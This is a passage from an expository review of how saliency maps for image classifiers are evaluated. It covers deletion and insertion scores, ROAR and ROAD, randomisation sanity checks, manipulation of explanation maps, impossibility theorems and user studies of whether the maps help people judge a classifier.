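RISE gives the irrelevant pixel a value of 0.75 because three quarters of the masks leave x₁ or x₂ visible. Its values are average scores, not shares of a total, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

### Testing a map by deleting what it highlights

If a map is right about which pixels matter, removing those pixels should lower the classifier's score quickly. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a general test for heatmaps by extending a procedure, often called pixel flipping, that Bach and colleagues had used on black-and-white images. The test ranks the regions of a photograph by their values in the map, alters them in that order and records how the score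 falls.

On three large collections of photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradient maps and the deconvnet. The team included inventors of the winning method, but the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a good map looks like.

Petsiuk and colleagues popularised two versions of the test. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the most to the least important, plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed and measures the area under the curve. Lower is better. For the insertion score, it starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores pixels in the same order, so higher is better. These are the results for ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, on ImageNet:

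| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE scored best on both tests, but it makes its maps by darkening regions and recording the probability, which is close to what the deletion test does. Sturmfels and colleagues saw a similar advantage when they used blurring both as a baseline and as a way to remove pixels.

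*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that the two scores also favour different kinds of map, with sharper maps doing better at deletion and more spread-out maps doing better at insertion. It prefers deletion, where its own method is strongest, because that test starts with the real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacements for the two tests because each can mislead a classifier. If an oval region appears on a plain grey canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. Blurring avoids such sharp outlines but is a poor way to delete small regions, since a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

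### The damage may lower the score

A photograph with part of it greyed out is unlike the images the network was trained on. When the class score falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar appearance of the altered image.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had survived, but the original network could not use it.

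### ROAR retrains the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It makes a saliency map for every training and test photograph, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered photographs. The more the accuracy falls, the better the maps have identified informative pixels.

They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

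The main experiment covered 18 ways of making maps, three collections of photographs and five levels of removal. It also included a version that kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest. With five networks for each of 540 altered datasets, this adds up to 2,700 training runs. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector, which knows nothing about the classifier. These are the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

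| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

The three standard methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad made gradients and integrated gradients even worse. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than chance.

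The paper's results include exceptions to its claim that the standard methods are worse than random at every level of removal. On bird photographs, removing the 10% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest left an accuracy of 58.47%, compared with 60.11% for random removal.

Part of the failure comes from how signs were treated. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive value to the most negative, so pixels with a strong negative effect were among the last removed. When they squared the values first, all three standard methods did slightly better than random. The 2013 gradient maps ignored signs, so the poor result for "gradient" in the table does not apply directly to them.

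### What retraining can't settle

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is different from the network the map was meant to explain. In the two-pixel example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ always carry the same information and that the original network happens to use only x₁. A faithful map highlights x₁. If ROAR removes x₁, the new network can learn to use x₂, so accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR may show no drop in accuracy until every copy of the information is removed, so they tested several levels of removal.

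These tests also require a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repetitions, which took 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The paper noted that integrated gradients did poorly despite the axioms it satisfies.

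The position and shape of the holes can also reveal the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a hole where the object was, so a retrained network can infer the side from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, and the good map gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the shapes of the holes, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

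### ROAD fills the gaps instead

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the removed pixels so that they are hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled-in pixels by their exact averages.

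ROAD's way of filling the holes made the results more consistent. A good map should do well whether the test removes the most important or the least important pixels first. The rankings of eight methods under these two orders had a correlation of about zero when the holes were filled with a constant colour, and about 0.6 with ROAD's filling. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Skipping it cut the computing time to less than 1% of ROAR's.

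Changing how the removed pixels were filled in also changed how particular methods ranked. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one with ordinary SmoothGrad came first under ROAD, ahead of the squared version and VarGrad. ROAR had found the opposite on ImageNet. The two tests used different images, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but neither can be taken as a general ranking of the methods.

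### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem with both ROAR and ROAD. They smoothed finished maps without using the network or the photograph. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, so it should not make a map a better explanation. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the kind of smoothing, and the average ROAD score in 76 or 78.

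This is probably because scattered holes are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a single large hole can hide a whole object. Song and colleagues showed this with photographs of birds, removing pixels at random without using any information about a classifier. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they removed half of the pixels individually, but 28% when they removed a single rectangle of the same area.

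This casts some doubt on the most striking result from ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Their random ranking also removed scattered pixels. A random rectangle would have been a harder baseline to beat, so some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the regions they removed.

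*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations scored slightly better than the paper's own method, and the paper suggested smoothness as the likely reason. Smoothing the new method's maps closed the gap.

### Scores that assume the classifier looks at the object

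The pointing game tests a saliency map without removing parts of the image. It counts a hit if the map's brightest point falls inside an outline or box that people have drawn around an object of the right class. The score is the percentage of hits.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported this localisation score for RISE but warned against giving it too much weight, because a map that correctly shows the classifier relying on the background counts as a miss. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore use such scores to complement deletion and insertion. Those two tests avoid this problem but use unnatural images.

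Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to do well at the pointing game, because the masks mark the smallest decisive region, whether or not it is on the object. On about 20,000 everyday photographs, the masks scored 37.5%, compared with 41.1% for Grad-CAM and 44.5% for occlusion. Always pointing at the centre of the photograph scored 27.9%, so a map can get many hits just because photographers tend to put objects in the middle.

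### How the choice of test changed the result for breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much these choices matter in medicine. They trained a vision transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. They compared seven saliency methods on 116 test scans, using several ways to remove patches.

Three of these replaced a patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values lay far outside the range of any real scan in the test set. The fourth, attention masking, blocked the other patches from using the removed one, so the network computed its answer without that patch and needed no artificial pixels. The table gives deletion scores for three of the methods, where lower is better.

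| Order of removal | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps appeared almost worthless, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order. All three were clearly better than random when attention masking was used instead. The black patches probably disrupted the network so badly that their order hardly mattered.

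The two best methods also changed order. Gradient attention rollout, which adds gradients to attention rollout, scored marginally higher than Grad-CAM with black patches but lower with white ones. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence that the replacement affects how good the maps seem is stronger than the evidence that it affects which method is best. Gong and colleagues had found Grad-CAM the worst of four methods on a vision-language model, so its success here may not extend to other transformers.

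Poolpol and colleagues found another way the comparison was unfair. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while a plain attention map is the same for every class, and much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from this difference. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of attention weights from the last layer.

The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, although the methods' deletion scores differed widely across the test set. A radiologist judging those maps by whether they marked the lesion would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

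## Do saliency maps reflect what the model has learned?

When a saliency map highlights a lesion in a medical scan, the network may not have learned to recognise lesions. A method that highlights conspicuous shapes in any picture would produce a similar map, whatever the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two randomisation tests that can expose such a method. Both tests destroy what a network has learned, make the map again and check whether it has changed. If it hasn't, the map can't help find faults in the network, because a faulty network would get the same map.

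### Scrambling the weights from the top down

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. The main version of the weight test replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers and makes a new map of the same photograph. It then randomises the layer below as well, and continues downwards until no trained weights remain. For Google's Inception v3, this took 17 steps. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest unchanged, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

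Adebayo and colleagues also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared the maps before and after by eye and with four measures:

- the rank correlation between the pixels' values, ignoring their signs
- the same correlation with the signs included
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the average, the spread and the pattern of values in small windows
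- the correlation between the directions of edges in the two maps.

To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four gave values very close to zero.

### Training on the wrong labels

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digits and the clothing pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They then trained networks on these labels until the networks gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

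They illustrate the purpose with CT scans. If someone assigned the diagnoses at random and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

### Which methods passed

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and becomes more disconnected |
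| Guided backpropagation | Stays the same | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change | Keeps the outline, but the signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on guided backpropagation, also failed. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the label test, like those of the plain gradient.

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that some widely used methods are independent of both the model and its training data. This applies to guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, but not to gradient maps in general, since the plain gradient, the oldest and noisiest of the methods, passed both tests.

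The failure of guided backpropagation was clear in a medical example. A network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, but its guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with entirely random weights.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than it appears to in the table. By structural similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, so the judgement that it passed depends on more than that measure.

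### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. When they multiplied a photograph by its detected edges, the result looked much like the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

Adebayo and colleagues worked out how the saliency map of an untrained network could show edges. In their example, the network has one filter of 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a ReLU at each position, and the score is the sum of the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform region, such as clear sky, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient.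 They suggested, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

A bird's outline in a saliency map is weak evidence that the network has learned what birds look like. A viewer who already knows the answer is "bird" will easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie and Zhang had explained this result mathematically a few months earlier. They analysed a network with one layer of random filters, in which a random weight v connects each filter's response to the class score. The backward signal at one patch of the image is

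signal = Σ v·w, summed over the filters w that respond to the patch

Guided backpropagation also leaves out every filter with a negative v. The filters that respond to a patch are those that resemble it at least slightly, but they differ from it in all directions. When all the weights are positive, the differences cancel and the resemblance remains.

For example, suppose a two-pixel patch has the values (1, 0) and eight filters point in evenly spaced directions. Only the filters (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) respond. With a weight of 1 each, they add up to (2.4, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. The true gradient also allows negative weights. With weights of 1, −1 and 1, the sum is (1, −1.4), which does not resemble the patch.

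Nie and Zhang proved that as the number of random filters in a network grows, the guided backpropagation map approaches the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. The gradient, by contrast, becomes random noise, which correctly reflects that the network has learned nothing.

The filters must be small, because a few hundred or a thousand random filters can cover the possible patterns in a small patch but not in a whole photograph. In the experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons. The deconvnet gave only noise in the simple network, but it recovered the image once the network included pooling, because the record of which values pooling kept contains information about the photograph.

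The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and Zhang gave an approximate argument, supported by experiments on VGG-16. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the picture loses part of the background. The rest is almost the same for every class. When Nie and Zhang kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers above them, the picture hardly changed.

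Guided backpropagation thus depends on which patterns a network's filters have learned to detect, but it reveals little about how the network uses those patterns to choose a class. In another experiment, a change too small to notice in an image of a panda made VGG-16 label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the pictures from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet stayed almost the same.

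### The display can hide a change of sign

In the randomisation tests, integrated gradients maps looked much the same but the signs of their values changed, and researchers disagreed about which result mattered. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps, both by eye and by measurement. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the similarity came from how the maps had been processed.

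With a black baseline, each attribution is the pixel's brightness times its average gradient, so black pixels get zero from any network and bright pixels tend to get large values, whether positive or negative. Here is an image of four pixels with two unrelated sets of gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
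| Average gradient, random network | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Attribution, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Attribution, random network | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

If the signs are ignored, both maps rank pixel 4 first, pixel 3 second and the black pixels last, so their rank correlation is 1. If the signs are kept, the correlation is −0.33, and pixel 4 is the strongest evidence for the class in one map and the strongest evidence against it in the other.

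Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. When Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test on 50 digits, leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They got almost the same value, 0.42, by multiplying digits by pairs of unrelated random maps, so the remaining similarity came from the digit. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

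Sundararajan and Taly also pointed out that the sum of the attributions approached zero as they scrambled the network. Stretching every map to full brightness hides this drop. They concluded that the workshop paper had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy, but they did not conclude that the maps are trustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues included the signed correlation in their full paper, and it confirmed that the signs change. They still objected that a digit's shape remains visible, so an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. The two positions are compatible because the values from integrated gradients depend on what the network has learned, but the usual way of displaying them hides much of that dependence. Showing positive and negative values in different colours helps, although the shape of the input remains visible.

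### The test images can determine the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a different objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that a test comparing the maps of a trained network and a random one could fail a method whose maps are correct. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a network that recognises digits should rely on the strokes, and a random network also responds mostly to them. Correct maps of the two networks could then look alike. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

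They therefore designed tasks in which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they removed the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and left the others unchanged. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify what had been added, if anything, both to 99% accuracy.

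A third task used pairs of small photographs. One came from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and "banana", and the other from a group that included "baboon" and "payphone". The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. After training, the network labeled about 77% of the pairs correctly.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed these tasks. When a photograph of an espresso was placed beside one of a baboon, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both photographs.

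Yona and Greenfeld showed this with example images rather than a numerical comparison, but the examples refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. A user who sees a clear outline in its map of an ordinary photograph still cannot tell whether the outline depends on anything the network learned. If such different methods both pass the test, the test is too easy for a pass to show that a method is good. Yona and Greenfeld suggested comparing methods separately for each task.

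### What a partly scrambled network keeps

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. The researchers, several of whom had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but they had scored worse in the weight test.

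They gave two reasons for distrusting the weight test as a way to rank methods. The first is that it rewards noise. Structural similarity includes a term for how two maps vary together, which is about zero when the maps are random noise. A method that returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score, even though its maps contained no information about the network. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise. This could also help explain why Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, scored poorly on the test.

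The other reason is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. If one of two equally large groups of neurons is at least ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, under random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive total.

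Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the network had barely changed, a faithful saliency map should also have changed very little.

These arguments explain why maps stay similar in the early steps of the test, but not why guided backpropagation gave the same picture after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. Nie and Zhang's theory does explain that result. The blurring test is also open to doubt, because removal tests can favour smoother maps.

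Binder and colleagues agree that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. They recommend using the test only to decide whether scrambling affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Ahmed and Syfullah's 2026 study of sign language used it in roughly this way, as one check alongside removing and restoring pixels.

### Results for object detectors

Whether a method passes can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the tests to three object detectors, which are programs that find and label objects in a photograph. Using 15 images, the researchers scored the randomised detectors' maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether a map looked like the output of an edge detector. A higher score means the map was more sensitive to the weights.

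| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it handles ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method returns the ordinary gradient, which had already passed on classifiers. Faster R-CNN's low score came partly from a chequerboard pattern in the maps. The ranking of the detectors is tentative because there were few images and the scores were given by eye, but the EfficientDet-D0 result shows that the same method can compute different things on different networks.

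### Changing the map without changing the answer

The randomisation tests detect maps that stay the same when the network changes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for the opposite fault, in which the map changes although the network and its answer do not. They searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would alter its saliency map as much as possible, limiting how far each pixel could change and requiring the predicted label to stay the same.

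Ghorbani and colleagues' program adjusts the photograph in up to 300 small steps. It can try to lower the values of the most important pixels, move the map's centre of mass, or concentrate the map in a region the attacker chooses. They tested it on 512 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, and the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were all vulnerable. They worried about doctors who use a map to decide where to take a biopsy, because an attacker could move the highlight without changing the diagnosis.

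This attack only had to preserve the label, so the class scores could still have moved. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, kept all the network's outputs nearly constant and chose in advance what the new map should look like. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖map(x′) − target map‖² + γ·‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

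where γ sets how much weight the search gives to preserving the output. They gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and made another photograph's map spell out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

The attack worked on six methods, including integrated gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation. In 100 attempts per method on VGG-16, the label never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. A similarly small change that switched an image's label from panda to "busby" had barely affected the guided backpropagation map, but that change was designed to alter the label, not the map.

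Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to the shape of the function that the network computes. A score with two pixels is enough to show it:

score = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 0.99) the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first pixel is bright in the map. At (0.99, 1) the score is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1), so only the second pixel is bright. The map changes because the ReLU creates a sharp bend in the function and a tiny step across the bend changes the gradient completely, and a large network has a great many such bends.

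They proved that for a smoothed network, the change in the normalised gradient between two images with the same score is at most

β · C · (distance between the images)

Here the distance is measured along the surface of images with that score, C depends on the weights, and β measures how sharp the bends are. Their remedy is to compute the map from a copy of the network with a smaller β, in which softplus, a rounded curve, replaces each ReLU. With β = 1, the gradients at the two points above are about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the map hardly changes between them. In the experiments, smoothing recovered the original maps and made new attacks much harder, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed more computation.

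In the example, however, both of the original maps were correct. A small increase in brightness raises the score only when applied to the brighter pixel, and a different pixel is brighter at each of the two points. Each gradient is accurate, but only for a tiny range of images. Smoothing gives a more stable map of a slightly different function.

Part of the fragility therefore comes from the classifier, and training can reduce it. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that networks whose predictions resist small changes to the image generally have more interpretable maps, which show recognizable structures from the photograph. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained networks on images of digits altered to disrupt the networks' saliency maps. The gradient maps became much more robust, with little effect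 on accuracy. In these experiments the networks themselves had changed, though a clearer map is not necessarily a more faithful one.

### A shift that leaves the network's output alone

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when someone adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to cancel it. A classifier with one input shows the effect. Adding 3 to the input raises the weighted input by 6, so a bias of −6 restores the output:

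| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 2 |
| Input | 1 | 4 |
| Bias | 0 | −6 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |

The two classifiers produce identical outputs for every image, but gradient times input is four times as large for one as for the other. Kindermans and colleagues found that this kind of shift caused many methods to assign credit incorrectly. They proposed a requirement called input invariance, under which a saliency method should respond to a change in the input only as the model does.

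Whether the jump from 2 to 8 is a fault depends on the baseline. Gradient times input compares the image with an input of zero. The original classifier outputs 0 for that input, so the difference to explain is 2. The shifted classifier outputs −6, so the difference is 8. Both numbers are correct, but zero no longer represents the same picture. If zero was black before the shift, black is now 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 3 gives 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, as before.

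The mistake is to treat zero as the absence of information, because what zero means depends on how the data were prepared. Some programs store black as zero, while others subtract the average colour first, which makes zero a mid-range shade. Gradient times input gives the user no way to correct for this, whereas DeepLIFT and integrated gradients let the user correct for it by applying the same shift to the baseline as to the data.

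### What no complete method can guarantee

All these tests examine particular methods, so a better method might pass them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on a whole family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The revised version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

The theorem covers methods that are complete (their attributions add up to the change in score) and linear. Linearity means that when a score is a sum of functions, one for each pixel, the method can work out each pixel's attribution from that pixel's function.

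One pixel is enough to see the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x)

Both f and g score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so any complete method must give the pixel an attribution of 1 for each. But brightening the pixel slightly, to 1.1, raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9. In larger images, a method could reflect this difference by shifting attribution between pixels, but linearity prevents this when the score is a sum of such functions.

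Suppose a user sees the attribution of 1 and wants to know whether brightening the pixel would raise the score. The correct answer is yes for f and no for g, so any rule that uses only the attribution has success rates on the two models that add up to 100%. A coin toss achieves the same total, and in this sense these methods can fail to improve on random guessing.

The argument requires a class of models that includes functions that bend like g, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. It also requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, so that the model can bend between them. The argument doesn't apply to models known to be linear.

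The theorem rules out a general guarantee that the attributions reveal how a model behaves near an image. It does not show that they mislead for most trained networks. It is also consistent with the original purpose of integrated gradients, which is to divide the difference between a model's output for an image and its output for a baseline among the input features. In the example, the attribution of 1 correctly accounts for that difference in both models.

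The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. At the image, the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly predicts the effect of a small change but not of a large one. Running the model on altered images works for changes of any size, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this once the user has a definite question. The question above can be answered by running f and g once more each, at 1.1.

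*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across training runs and complete. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers all the features, not that attributions add up to a total. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, and one training run produces a model that uses only the first while another produces a model that uses only the second. The two models give the same answer for every real image, but a faithful ranking must put a different pixel first for each model, so it cannot be stable.

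One way to get stable attributions is to average them over many trained models. In this example, the average gives the two pixels equal credit, which describes neither model. The instability is harmless to someone checking a particular classifier, because the two models do use different pixels. But it matters to a scientist using the map to learn which measurements are related to a disease, because the map from another training run could highlight a different one.

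## Do saliency maps help people judge a classifier?

A map can be faithful to a classifier and still not help the person looking at it. To find out whether maps help, researchers have to compare people who see them with people who don't. The two best-known successes did not include this comparison.

### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

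"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students saw ten photographs that a classifier had labeled as huskies or wolves. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw LIME's maps of the same photographs, which mark the patches that most influenced each label, and answered the questions again.

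| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group looked at the photographs twice without maps, so a second look may explain part of the change. Nearly half of the students had named the cue before they saw any map.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a version trained after the researchers removed many such words. The original had higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) but did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers who saw the influential words were good at picking the classifier that did better on new pages. This experiment also had no comparison group that chose without explanations.

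### A tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described a flaw that, unlike the snow, nobody had planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to study an older kind of classifier than a neural network, based on statistics of small visual patterns. For some photographs of horses, the map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag.

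The researchers then edited the photographs to check whether the tag highlighted by the map affected the classifier's answer. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. Both classifiers had high test accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

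LRP also helped Lapuschkin and colleagues understand a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. The maps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. They predicted whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results on them, and half also saw LRP maps of these examples.

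Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant, and guessing would give about 50%. Both groups overestimated the network, expecting it to succeed in 67.3% of cases when it succeeded in 42.9%. Their predictions were worse than chance on the photographs it got wrong.

The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed what the network seemed to respond to, 83.9% of the features named by those with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% for those without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the network's answer but have no particular location.

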